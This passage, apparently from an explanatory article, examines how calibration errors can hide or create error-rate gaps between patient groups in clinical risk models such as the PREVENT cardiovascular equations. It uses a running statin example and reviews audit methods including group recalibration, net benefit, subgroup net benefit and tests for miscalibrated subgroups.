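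With the broader criteria, which include the 3% threshold and the 30-year risk, the total rises by 20.8 million. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a separate estimate of nearly 25 million. Black adults gain least here too, at 6.2 percentage points, compared with 11 to 12.5 for the other groups. Diao and colleagues think the likely reason is the removal of race from the equations. Their survey doesn't follow people over time, so it can't show whether the old scores were too high for Black adults or the new ones are too low.

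### PREVENT's calibration by group

Studies that follow patients give a partial answer. Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations*, used the records of 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California. They sorted the patients into ten bands of predicted risk and fitted a line relating observed risk to predicted risk across the bands. A slope below 1 means PREVENT overestimates risk, and a slope above 1 means it underestimates risk. The last column below is a rough conversion of the slope that assumes the line passes through zero.

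| Group | Patients with an event during follow-up | Calibration slope (95% interval) | Implied threshold at a score of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.1% | 0.86 (0.80 to 0.92) | 4.3% |
| Hispanic | 3.5% | 1.03 (0.96 to 1.10) | 5.2% |
| White | 4.5% | 1.08 (1.04 to 1.12) | 5.4% |
| Black | 5.2% | 1.21 (1.10 to 1.33) | 6.1% |

The slopes rise in the same order as the event rates. A model that does not use race would produce this pattern if some of the difference in incidence came from causes not captured by its inputs. Average follow-up was similar in the four groups, between 7.7 and 8.4 years, so differences in follow-up are unlikely to explain the pattern.

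These calibration errors would tend to hide differences in error rates between groups. Black patients have the highest event rate, but their implied threshold also seems to be the highest, which lowers their true and false positive rates. Asian patients have the lowest event rate and seem to have the lowest implied threshold, which raises both rates. If the slopes hold near a score of 5%, an equalized odds audit of PREVENT would show a smaller gap between these two groups than it would with calibrated scores.

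The slope also varied within the category "Asian", from 0.71 for Filipino patients and 0.77 for Chinese patients to 1.01 for Asian Indian patients. At a score of 5%, the same rough conversion gives implied thresholds of 3.6%, 3.9% and 5.1%, respectively.

A second study, from Southern California, found miscalibration in the same direction. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 members of one health system. For all cardiovascular disease, including heart failure, the ratio of predicted to observed risk was 0.84 in white adults and 1.18 in Asian adults, so the equations underestimated risk in the first group and overestimated it in the second. The inverse ratios, 1.19 and 0.85, are close to Yan and colleagues' slopes of 1.18 and 0.84 for the same outcome. The two studies measured calibration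 differently, so the close match is partly luck, but it makes it less likely that the pattern is specific to one health system. Statin thresholds apply to a narrower outcome that excludes heart failure, so these ratios do not translate directly into implied thresholds for statins.

Yan and colleagues still found that PREVENT outperformed the older equations overall and in each racial and ethnic group. Results elsewhere are mixed. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) describes a comparison in three health systems, in which PREVENT was better calibrated than the older equations at Penn but worse calibrated at Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai. The researchers who ran the comparison recommend that health systems evaluate and calibrate such tools locally.

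### PREVENT's ranking across groups

Other recent work on PREVENT examines ranking. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (August 2026), Wang, Hong and colleagues pointed out that an AUROC calculated within a group ignores how its members rank against everyone else. They proposed group-level versions of the AUROC and the concordance index that count every pair of patients in which at least one belongs to the group. The concordance index is the probability that, of two patients, the one who has an event sooner has the higher score. They then tested PREVENT on US health records, with 166,088 people in the test set.

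| Group | Concordance, within group | Concordance, group-level | AUROC, within group | AUROC, group-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Hispanic | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Public insurance | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

PREVENT ranks patients about equally well within each racial and ethnic group. The group-level figures differ more, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of disparities that the usual measures miss. But the two group-level measures contradict each other. Asian patients have the highest figure of the three racial groups by concordance and the lowest by AUROC. Patients with public insurance have a very low figure by concordance and the highest in the table by AUROC. Either group-level measure alone is therefore weak evidence that PREVENT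 serves a particular group badly. The within-group figures for patients with public insurance are firmer evidence, because they are low by both measures.

*Towards Fair Predictions*, another 2026 paper, reports that PREVENT's concordance was 0.825 within women and 0.745 within men. For pairs of one woman and one man, concordance was 0.815 or 0.755, depending on which of them had the event first. The paper concludes that PREVENT has no substantial disparity in ranking across the sexes.

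Measures of ranking across groups have the same weakness as error rates, because they depend on the risk distribution even when every score is correct. In the running example, correct scores give an 87.9% chance that a patient from H who has an event ranks above a patient from L who does not, counting ties as half. When the patient with the event is from L and the one without is from H, the chance is only 47.2%, because most people in L are at low risk. Inflating L's scores by 60% changes these figures to 79.7% and 64.3%. The gap shrinks from 40.7 percentage points to 15.4, even though L's scores are now wrong and the order of patients within each group has not changed.

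## Is an error-rate gap in a well-calibrated model unfair?

With correct scores and a single threshold, doctors offer a statin to 71.4% of the people in H who will have a heart attack or stroke, but to only 35.7% of such people in L. Researchers disagree about whether this gap is unfair to the people in L. The question comes up often because, according to *The ethics of data mining in healthcare*, equal opportunity and equalized odds are the most common definitions of fairness in clinical prediction.

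### The case for a single threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a common threshold, and Pfohl and colleagues made the same case for medicine in 2022. The argument begins with one patient. Suppose a statin brings a benefit b to a person who would otherwise have an event, and a harm c to a person who would not. At risk r, the expected net benefit is

r × b − (1 − r) × c

This is positive when r exceeds c/(b + c). A threshold of 7.5% therefore implies that b is 12.3 times c. The table uses c as the unit.

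| True risk | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.85 | 0.85 | +1.00 |
| 5% | 0.62 | 0.95 | −0.33 |
| 2% | 0.25 | 0.98 | −0.73 |

Treating only the 100 patients at 15% gives L 100 units, and the same rule gives H 400. Whatever a group's risk distribution, its total is highest when doctors treat everyone with a positive net benefit and nobody else, so the same threshold is best for both L and H.

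Doctors could close the TPR gap in two ways, but each would leave one group worse off. If they treated patients in L with a risk of 5% or higher, L's TPR would rise to 71.4%, but its total would fall from 100 units to zero. If they instead withheld the drug from a random half of H's patients with a 15% risk, H's TPR would fall to 35.7% and its total would fall from 400 units to 200.

In Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' diabetes data, doctors could equalize the false negative rates of white and Asian patients only by replacing the shared screening threshold of 1.5% with 0.9% for white patients and 2.5% for Asian patients. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test, while a white patient with a 1% risk would get a test whose drawbacks outweigh its expected benefit.

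The argument assumes that the scores are correct, that the recorded outcome is the one that matters, that there is enough treatment for everyone above the threshold, and that treating one patient does not affect others. It also assumes that the benefit and harm of treatment are the same in both groups. If b were more than 54% larger in L than in H, the 300 patients in L at 5% risk would gain from a statin, but a common threshold would leave them untreated. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept different thresholds in such cases. For example, a court might set a higher threshold for detaining single parents because detaining them does more social harm.

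### The claim of patients whom the model misses

A person in L who has a heart attack while not taking a statin suffers a harm, even if the doctor followed the best available rule. Chakradeo and colleagues point out that unequal model performance, whatever its cause, can lead to unequal outcomes.

Pfohl, Duan and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Fair Clinical Risk Prediction*, developed this concern into an argument for equalized odds. They want a clinical policy to give every group the same expected benefit, compared separately among patients who have the outcome and patients who do not. If benefit depends only on whether the model errs, this requirement is the same as equalized odds. In the running example, people who will have an event gain an average of 8.8 units in H and 4.4 in L. People who will not have one lose an average of 0.37 units in H and 0.09 in L, so the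 second comparison favours L.

Pfohl and Shah co-wrote that paper and later the 2022 paper, which argues instead for calibrated models and a threshold based on benefits and harms. Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome, while a common threshold compares people with the same risk. Of the 300 people in L at 5% risk, 15 will have an event, but doctors cannot tell which ones when they decide whom to treat. To reach those 15, they must treat all 300. The 400 people in H at 5% risk, 20 of whom will have an event, could then reasonably ask why they get no statin.

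The numbers of missed events are also closer than the rates, at 27 in L and 24 in H. Someone who thinks 51 missed events are too many has a reason to lower the threshold for everyone. At a 5% threshold, the TPR would be 95.2% in H and 71.4% in L, and doctors would miss 16 events in total.

Another argument concerns why incidence differs between groups. Pfohl and colleagues (2025) attribute some differences in health between racial and ethnic groups to unequal exposure to social and structural causes of illness. An accurate model reproduces such differences, which critics may see as perpetuating an injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that past discrimination does not make an estimate of current risk inaccurate or show that altering the scores would lead to better results.

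In medicine, equalizing error rates would also be an odd remedy for this injustice. If injustice has raised the incidence in H, a common threshold already gives H the higher TPR. Equalizing the rates would mean treating fewer people in H or more in L, and neither would compensate H. The argument for equal error rates is stronger in a criminal court, where a higher incidence tends to bring a higher FPR and therefore more needless detention.

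Hardt and colleagues argue that equalized odds shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has an incentive to collect better data. This incentive could work for a bank, which loses profit until its predictions improve. It works less well for a hospital that meets the requirement by changing thresholds or scores, because patients bear much of the burden.

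Better data can still narrow a gap without this loss. Suppose a new test could split the 300 patients in L at 5% risk into 60 at 17% and 240 at 2%. Doctors would treat the 60, raising L's TPR from 35.7% to 60% and its total benefit from 100 to 176 units. An error-rate gap is therefore a good reason to look for better information. But the size of the gap does not show how much information is missing, because risk distributions can differ even when the inputs are good.

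Closing the gap with wrong scores has none of these advantages. It leads to overtreatment in L or undertreatment in H, and the strong penalties in the heart-disease experiments reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. Someone who believes that patients in L should be treated at a risk of 5% or higher could propose that threshold openly, and doctors and patients could debate it. Inflating L's scores has the same effect as lowering its threshold, but without anyone having agreed to the change.

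### Rules and consequences

The dispute is partly about ethical theory. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (Card and Smith, 2020) contrasts consequentialism, which judges actions only by their outcomes, with deontological theories, which forbid or require some actions whatever the outcome. The case for a single threshold is consequentialist because it adds up benefits and harms. A supporter of equalized odds could instead treat it as a rule that doctors should follow even when doing so lowers the net benefit.

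Chohlas-Wood and colleagues consider both views defensible in principle, but they want supporters of a rule to acknowledge its downsides. Some people oppose the use of race in medical models because it may reinforce damaging beliefs about inherent differences between racial groups. In the diabetes data, leaving race out of the model would mean that nearly 14% of Asian patients missed a screening they could expect to benefit from. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues find it difficult to see a justification for equal error rates based on consequences in this example.

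Adding up benefits also has a weakness. Card and Smith point out that the total can be the same whether benefits are distributed equally or very unequally. A consequentialist might respond by giving extra weight to patients in a disadvantaged group. For statins, however, this would not change the best threshold, because the extra weight would multiply both the benefits and the harms for that group, leaving the break-even risk at 7.5%.

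### The same statistics from different causes

Hardt and colleagues describe a limitation of their own criterion that also applies to calibration. They imagine two ways the best possible loan score could arise. In the first, one group repays more often, and the score combines a person's financial activity with group membership or a stand-in for it, such as the language spoken at home. In the second, only a person's income determines the chance of repayment, incomes differ between the groups, and the score is income.

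With suitable numbers, the outcome, the group and the score have the same joint distribution in both cases. TPRs, FPRs and calibration curves depend only on that distribution, so they are identical for the two scores. Many people would still object to the first score but not the second. To judge whether a gap is unfair, an auditor also needs to know what the inputs mean and why the groups differ.

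### Calibrated scores that fail a group

Long argues against equal FPRs as a measure of fairness, but he agrees that calibration alone does not make a score fair. The simplest example is a model that uses no measurements for patients in L and gives all 1,000 of them the group's average risk of 4.2%. The scores are calibrated, because 4.2% of these patients will have an event. But 4.2% is below the 7.5% treatment threshold, so doctors treat no one and miss all 42 events, and L's total benefit falls from 100 units to zero.

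L's calibration curve would be a single point on the diagonal, which would not concern an auditor. But the TPR would be zero in L and 71.4% in H. This gap is a useful warning because it would lead someone to ask why the model never identifies a high-risk patient in L.

Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of scoring to redlining, the illegal practice of denying people loans because of where they live. A bank that wanted to turn away Black applicants could score everyone by neighbourhood alone. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood defaulted equally often, the scores would be calibrated, but the bank could still use them to refuse creditworthy Black applicants who lived in areas with high default rates. A developer who carelessly left out an important predictor could produce a similar result.

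Both kinds of check can miss a smaller loss of information. Suppose the model cannot separate the patients in L at 15% risk from those at 5%, although a better model could. It gives all 400 patients their average risk, exactly 7.5%, and doctors treat them all. The TPR is 71.4% and the FPR is 38.6%, the same as under the 60% inflation, but now the scores are calibrated. L's total benefit is again zero. The AUROC in L falls only from 0.70 to 0.66, so the clearest evidence of a problem would be a model that separates the 15% patients from the 5% patients.

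Developers could also do this deliberately. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) worked out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates at a given threshold shared by all groups, and developed an algorithm that searches for the most accurate scores of this kind. Applied to COMPAS, the method eliminated the differences in error rates and kept the scores calibrated. So an auditor who finds both properties in a model should still ask whether its developers discarded useful information.

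Some clinical audits already report several measures. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* examined calibration, AUROC, error rates and predictive values in each racial and ethnic group. It used a low threshold of 5% for the error rates and predictive values because detecting recurrences is critical in follow-up care.

### When the records measure the wrong outcome

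All of these checks compare scores with recorded outcomes, so they can miss errors in the records. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known example, a commercial score that helped a US health system choose patients for a programme of extra care. The score was meant to identify patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted their medical costs.

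The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, average costs in the following year were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. But Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the health system automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

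Cost is a poor measure of illness when access to care is unequal. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. When Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection in which Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally sick, the share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Obermeyer and colleagues found this bias by comparing the scores with a separate measure of health. A calibration curve for costs would not have revealed it, because the scores matched the costs. Error rates would also have missed it if an auditor had defined the outcome as high cost, because a very sick patient with low medical bills would count as a true negative.

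The same problem can arise with a yes-or-no outcome. Suppose patients in group K have 1.5 times the true risk of those in H at every level, but a third of K's heart attacks and strokes are never recorded. Trained on these records, the model gives K the same scores as H.

| | H | K, according to the records | K, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of the 400 patients scored 15% | 15% | 15% | 22.5% |
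| Risk of the 400 patients scored 5% | 5% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Risk of the 200 patients scored 2% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Events | 84 | 84 | 126 |
| TPR | 71.4% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| FPR | 37.1% | 37.1% | 35.5% |

H and K are identical in the records, so no fairness measure could show a difference between them. But 400 patients in K actually have a risk of 7.5%, which meets the guideline's threshold, and they get no statin. Complete records would reveal the miscalibration, but the TPRs would still be equal and the FPRs would differ by only 1.6 points.

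Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this kind of error in their diabetes data, which included doctors' diagnoses as well as blood tests for everyone surveyed. They trained a model to predict the diagnoses alone and compared its scores with a fuller measure that also used the blood tests. The model underestimated risk in every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though race and ethnicity were among its inputs. Most hospitals don't have these blood tests for patients doctors never examined. Corbett-Davies and Goel consider errors in the recorded outcome perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair machine learning.

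### When there is not enough treatment for everyone

Statins are not scarce, and by the guideline's weighing a person at 2% risk is better off without one. A high score is therefore no advantage in itself, and doctor and patient both want an accurate estimate. The extra-care programme is different. Many people below the cutoff could also benefit, so patients have a reason to want a high score, and a place for one patient can mean no place for another. (With involuntary psychiatric commitment, the people concerned usually want a low score.)

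The argument about error rates changes when resources are scarce. Suppose a clinic has 250 places on a programme that would help every patient in H and L in proportion to their risk. Of the 500 patients at 15% risk, 400 are in H and 100 are in L, and selecting any 250 of them would do the same total good. A lottery among them would select about 200 from H and 50 from L, giving TPRs of 35.7% and 17.9%. Selecting 167 from H and 83 from L would instead make both TPRs about 30%.

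Equal opportunity would then not reduce total benefit, so the main objection to it in the statin example would not apply. But a patient in L at 15% risk would have an 83% chance of a place, while a patient in H at the same risk would have only a 42% chance. Treating people with the same outcome equally would still conflict with treating people with the same risk equally.

Miscalibration also harms different people when places are scarce. If a model used to prescribe statins inflates L's scores, patients in L get unnecessary treatment but nothing changes for H. In the programme, the same inflation would put all 100 patients in L with a 15% risk ahead of everyone in H, so H would get 150 places instead of about 200.

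When places are limited, giving extra weight to a disadvantaged group can change the best decision, because each place given to one group is unavailable to the other. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) notes that bringing the thresholds of underserved groups closer to the clinical optimum may help the worst-off group while somewhat reducing the total benefit.

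Chohlas-Wood and colleagues surveyed 144 Americans about a similar choice outside medicine. Respondents considered a fictional city with a $10,000 budget for rides to court and equal numbers of Black and white residents with upcoming court dates. The Black residents lived farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. The most efficient plan would get 730 more people to court, with about 30% of the rides going to Black residents. An even split would get 710 more people there. Only 19% of respondents preferred the most efficient plan, and the most popular choice was the even split. The survey was small and the city fictional, but most respondents were willing to give up some total benefit for a different distribution.

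Doctors sometimes use the same estimate for both kinds of decision. For example, they use estimated kidney function to choose drug doses, where accuracy helps each patient, and to prioritize patients for transplants, where patients compete for organs. An error-rate gap that is harmless in dosing could be unfair in transplant decisions.

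## How can an audit tell whether miscalibration is hiding a gap?

An audit that compares only error rates would pass the model with inflated scores in L and fail the model with correct ones. Adding more measures does not necessarily help. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment*, a study of screening in older people, reported the AUROC, the calibration slope and the differences in FPR and FNR for each subgroup. The researchers explored changing the thresholds if a deviation exceeded 0.10. The calibration slope shows whether scores are too spread out (below 1) or too bunched together (above 1).

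After the inflation, H and L have AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.70, calibration slopes of 1 and 0.95, and error rates that differ by at most 0.015. These differences are all within the tolerance, yet doctors treat patients in L once their true risk reaches 4.7% and patients in H only once it reaches 7.5%. With correct scores, the FNRs would differ by 0.36, and the same rule would lead the researchers to reconsider thresholds that were right.

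### A procedure in six steps

The following procedure uses the same records as an ordinary audit of error rates.

1. Fix the patients, the outcome and the decision threshold before looking at any results.
2. Draw a calibration curve with confidence intervals for each group, and read off the observed risk at the decision threshold. This is the group's implied threshold.
3. Calculate each group's TPR and FPR from the scores that doctors use now.
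4. Recalibrate the scores separately in each group on one part of the data, and recalculate the TPR and FPR on the other part.
5. Compare the gaps before and after recalibration.
6. Check how well the model ranks patients within each group.

Most of these steps come from published work. Van Calster and colleagues recommend calibration plots with confidence intervals and mention subgroup plots as a way to assess fairness. The implied threshold gives the same information as the threshold calibration error in the six-cohort experiment, whose researchers also recalculated error rates after group recalibration. The study of lung cancer patients at five centres compared rates before and after a correction for each centre. The interpretation follows from arithmetic, because recalibration that preserves the order of patients moves a group along its own ROC curve, so the change in a gap shows how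 much miscalibration had added or hidden.

The choice of patients matters because doctors may already have acted on the scores. Neher and Wolfson (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* that effective treatment can make a correct model appear to overestimate risk. Suppose everyone in H at 15% risk took a statin that cut the risk by 27.5%, the figure assumed in the insurance experiment. Only 10.9% of them would have an event, so a correct score would look too high. The measured TPR would also drop from 71.4% to 64.4%, because the drug would have prevented some of the events the model predicted.

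Neher and Wolfson therefore estimate the outcome each patient would have had without treatment. They combine a model of outcomes among untreated patients with a model of who receives treatment, and the estimate is reliable in large samples if either model is right. But this works only if the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. It also requires comparable untreated patients, which is a problem if doctors treat everyone above the threshold.

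For the recalibration step, Van Calster and colleagues use logistic recalibration, which fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the log-odds of the score. In L, with the inflated scores, this gives approximately

corrected log-odds = −0.63 + 0.95 × log-odds of the score

The formula turns scores of 3.2%, 8% and 24% into scores close to 2%, 5% and 15%, which restores the gaps that the correct model produced. The procedure fits and tests the correction on separate data because using the same patients for both would make the corrected scores look better than they are.

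The table lists some patterns that an auditor might find, with the most likely reading of each.

| Error rates now | Implied thresholds | Error rates after group recalibration | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | Equal | Miscalibration is not hiding a gap |
| Equal | Different | Different | Miscalibration was hiding a gap, as in L |
| TPR and FPR both higher in one group | Equal | Still different | The groups have different risk distributions |
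| TPR and FPR both higher in one group | Lower in that group | Equal | Miscalibration created the gap |
| TPR lower in one group, FPR equal or higher | Equal | Still different | The model separates that group's patients less well |

When one group has both a higher TPR and a higher FPR, the implied thresholds help distinguish the possible causes. Real gaps will often have more than one cause, so recalibration may, for example, shrink a gap by half.

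The ranking check is necessary even when scores are calibrated and error rates are equal, because a model can meet both conditions without separating patients at 15% risk from those at 5%, as the previous section showed. Recalibration that preserves the order of patients cannot fix this. None of the steps detects mismeasured outcomes in the records.

### What the flags are worth

Net benefit combines true and false positives into one figure for the value of a model's decisions. For N patients and a decision threshold t,

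net benefit = (true positives)/N − [t/(1 − t)] × (false positives)/N

At a threshold of 7.5%, the factor t/(1 − t) is 0.081, which corresponds to about 12 unnecessary prescriptions for each necessary one.

| Per 1,000 patients | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, correct scores | 60 | 340 | 32.4 |
| H, everyone treated | 84 | 916 | 9.7 |
| L, correct scores | 15 | 85 | 8.1 |
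| L, inflated scores | 30 | 370 | 0 |
| L, everyone treated | 42 | 958 | −35.7 |

A net benefit of 32.4 is worth as much as 32.4 necessary prescriptions with no unnecessary ones. The totals of 400 and 100 units in the previous section express the same results in units of harm. In L, the inflation adds 15 true positives and 285 false positives, and the false positives cancel out 23.1 true positives. The net benefit therefore drops by 8.1 to exactly zero, the same as if doctors treated nobody.

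Van Calster and colleagues consider a model useful only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating everyone and treating nobody. They warn that miscalibration at the threshold can make a model harmful, meaning worse than one of these policies. If the inflation in L were large enough to also flag the patients at 2% risk, the model would be harmful to L, with a net benefit of −35.7.

The net benefits for H and L are not directly comparable because net benefit cannot exceed incidence, which limits it to 84 per 1,000 in H and 42 in L. H's higher figure is therefore not evidence of unfairness. Comparing each group with itself before and after recalibration is more informative. Recalibration leaves H at 32.4 and raises L from zero to 8.1, so the inflated scores had eliminated L's entire net benefit.

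Researchers usually plot net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds, which gives a decision curve. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, clinicians from several countries agreed on a range from 5% to 40%, and the model had a higher net benefit than both simple policies throughout.

*Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* describes a real model that resembles the inflated one. It uses insurance claims to predict low blood sodium in older people. With its original scores, the model had no net benefit at any threshold. After recalibration, its net benefit at a threshold of 0.2% equaled about two true positives per 10,000 people screened.

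The researchers made one correction for the whole population, which left an error in people aged 65 to 69, who had the lowest incidence. The calibration intercept for this group was about −0.43, so the true odds were about 0.65 times the predicted odds, and a score of 0.2% would correspond to a risk of about 0.13%. One correction for everyone can therefore leave groups with different implied thresholds.

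### Comparing benefit between groups

If doctors treat nobody, net benefit is zero in every group, even though more people fall ill in a group with a higher incidence. In *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues add a term for this difference:

subgroup net benefit = 1 − p + λ × net benefit

Here p is the group's incidence, and λ is the benefit of treating a person who would have the outcome, as a fraction of the benefit of not having the outcome. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues suggest using the treatment's relative risk reduction for λ. If nobody in a group is treated, the group scores 1 when nobody has the outcome and 0 when everyone does.

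With λ set at 0.275 for a statin, the running example gives these results.

| Per 10,000 patients | H | L | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 9,160 | 9,580 | 420 |
| Correct scores in both groups | 9,249 | 9,602 | 353 |
| Inflated scores in L | 9,249 | 9,580 | 331 |

The difference between the groups is smallest with the inflated scores, but only because L has lost its benefit. An auditor should therefore look at the figure for each group as well as the difference between groups. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues saw a similar effect when they simulated treating a random 5% of people. The difference between groups shrank, but every group was worse off than with no treatment.

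The measure was tested on two sets of models built from UK Biobank, a large British research database. The first set predicted type 2 diabetes within five years in 477,558 people, so that doctors could refer those with a risk of at least 15% to a lifestyle programme. The programme was assumed to reduce risk by 58%.

| Per 10,000 people | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody referred | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
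| Model that uses ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |

The model that used ethnicity helped every group and narrowed the difference between white and Asian people by 48 (95% interval 32 to 66). A model without ethnicity gave Asian people 32 fewer units of benefit (16 to 49). Its calibration intercept had already shown that it underestimated their risk, and subgroup net benefit measured the effect of that error.

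The second set of models predicted lung cancer within six years, with a CT scan for anyone at 1.5% risk or more. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues compared five groups defined by how deprived their area was. The most deprived group gained the most, at 5.0 units per 10,000 people, and including deprivation as an input made no meaningful difference.

When the researchers limited scans to 3% of the population, they had to choose between maximizing total benefit and maximizing benefit for the most deprived group. Across the reasonable options, the total varied by only 0.8 units per 10,000 people, while the figure for the most deprived group varied by 4.2. In this case, giving priority to the most deprived group would reduce the total benefit very little.

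Subgroup net benefit is collapsible, meaning that the population's value is the average of the groups' values, weighted by group size. So when there is no limit on treatment, choosing the best policy for each group also gives the best result overall.

The measure needs a value for λ as well as a decision threshold, and both may differ between groups. It also doesn't correct for outcomes that are recorded less accurately in one group. In the diabetes data, only 2.1% of people were Asian and 1.6% were Black, so the figures for these groups are less precise than those for white people.

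### Comparing groups at the same scores

Net benefit measures the cost of an error but doesn't identify its cause. Controlled evaluation, the method that Pfohl and colleagues proposed in 2025, can help to find it. To match the population to a group on a variable V, such as the risk score, the auditor gives each person a weight proportional to P(group | V), and then calculates

difference = performance in the group − performance in the weighted population

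In the running example with correct scores, the TPR is 35.7% in L and 59.5% in the two groups together. If we weight the combined population to match L, so that 10% of it has a score of 15%, 30% has a score of 5% and 60% has a score of 2%, its TPR also becomes 35.7%. The distribution of scores therefore explains the whole difference.

The group-blind model in the symptom example gives the opposite result. It satisfies equalized odds, since both groups have the same TPR and FPR, but controlled evaluation reveals that it is miscalibrated. In A, 4% of people are ill, compared with 8% of the whole population. Weighting the population to match A's scores lowers the 8% only to 7.4%. A difference of 3.4 percentage points remains, so the same score means a lower risk in A than in the population.

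A poor model can also produce a difference of zero. If a model gives everyone in L a score of 4.2% and everyone in H a score of 8.4%, the groups have no scores in common. Weighting the population to L's scores then leaves only L's patients, so the difference is zero for every measure. The comparison doesn't show that the model can't identify any high-risk patients in L.

Pfohl and colleagues describe a related problem when V is the set of inputs. Suppose people with the same inputs have the same risk in both groups, and a group-blind model fits the data very badly. Its performance may differ greatly between groups because one group has more of the patients whose risk it predicts badly. Controlling for the inputs removes this difference, just as it would for the best possible model. The auditor could therefore mistake avoidable error for an unavoidable result of who is in each group.

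The method also needs scores that occur in both groups. If the auditor applied it to H and L with the inflated scores, it would again compare L with itself, because L's three scores (3.2%, 8% and 24%) do not occur in H. Grouping similar scores could create some overlap, but wide score bands would mix patients whom doctors treat differently.

Pfohl and colleagues tested controlled evaluation on simulated data and US census records, not on clinical data. They recommend using it alongside ordinary comparisons between groups.

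### Searching for miscalibrated groups

All of these methods require the auditor to name the groups in advance. A model could be calibrated for women and for older people but not for older women. Checking every combination of characteristics soon leaves too few patients in each group.

*Is this Model Reliable for Everyone?* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) presents a test for whether the scores are wrong by more than a chosen tolerance in any group, however that group is defined.

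1. Use part of the data to train several models that predict the audited model's error for each patient.
2. Sort the remaining patients by predicted error, starting with the largest.
3. Go down this list, adding up the observed errors beyond the tolerance, with more weight on patients whose predicted error is larger.
4. Compare the highest point of the running total with the values that chance would produce if no score were wrong by more than the tolerance.

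If a miscalibrated group exists and the error models detect it, its patients cluster at the top of the list. The running total rises as these patients are added, then levels off or falls. An early peak suggests that the group is small.

Feng and colleagues applied the test to a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days at a San Francisco hospital. Using a tolerance of 5 percentage points, they found that the model overestimated risk, apparently in a small group of patients. Apart from the score itself, the most useful variable for detecting these errors was the number of contacts a patient had had with the hospital.

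The tolerance for calibration error has to suit the treatment decision. In L, the inflated scores are 9 points too high for patients at 15% risk, 3 points too high for those at 5% and 1.2 points too high for those at 2%. An audit with a tolerance of 5 points would flag only the scores of the 100 patients at 15% risk, whose treatment the error does not change, and would miss the error in the scores of the 300 patients whose treatment it does change.

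With a tolerance of zero, the test can detect errors too small to matter. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, used this setting to audit the winner of a 2020 competition to detect melanoma in skin images. The model's AUROC was almost the same for women (0.946) and men (0.951) on the competition's 10,982 images, but the calibration test found both overestimated and underestimated risks. Age was the patient characteristic most closely linked to the errors.

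Skin tone did not appear to be a strong factor in a second set of 603 images. However, on a scale of six skin types from lightest to darkest, that set had only 22 images of the fourth type and none of the fifth or sixth, so it provides very little evidence about people with darker skin. Dominique and colleagues also note that the method never identified more than one miscalibrated group per test, perhaps because it is less sensitive to small or overlapping groups.

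In August 2026, Neher and Wolfson proposed the "unfairness tree", a method that describes the groups it finds. It repeatedly splits patients by the characteristic along which the model's performance varies most clearly, and stops when no further split is statistically significant. To test calibration, it compares how observed and predicted events are spread across the values of each characteristic.

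Suppose the characteristic is membership of H or L. L has 42 of the 126 observed events, or 33.3%. With the inflated scores, it has 67.2 of the 151.2 predicted events, or 44.4%. The test would treat this difference of 11.1 percentage points as a sign of miscalibration. (If the scores in both groups were 60% too high, L's shares would both be 33.3%, so this comparison finds only errors that differ between patients.)

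The auditor can choose the TPR instead of calibration. The tree then compares each group's share of all events with its share of events among flagged patients.

| L's share | Correct scores | Scores in L inflated by 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Observed events | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Predicted events | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Events among flagged patients | 20.0% | 33.3% |

A tree based on the TPR would tend to separate H from L when the scores are correct and find no difference when they are inflated, while a tree based on calibration would do the reverse. An auditor who automates the search for groups therefore still has to choose the right measure.

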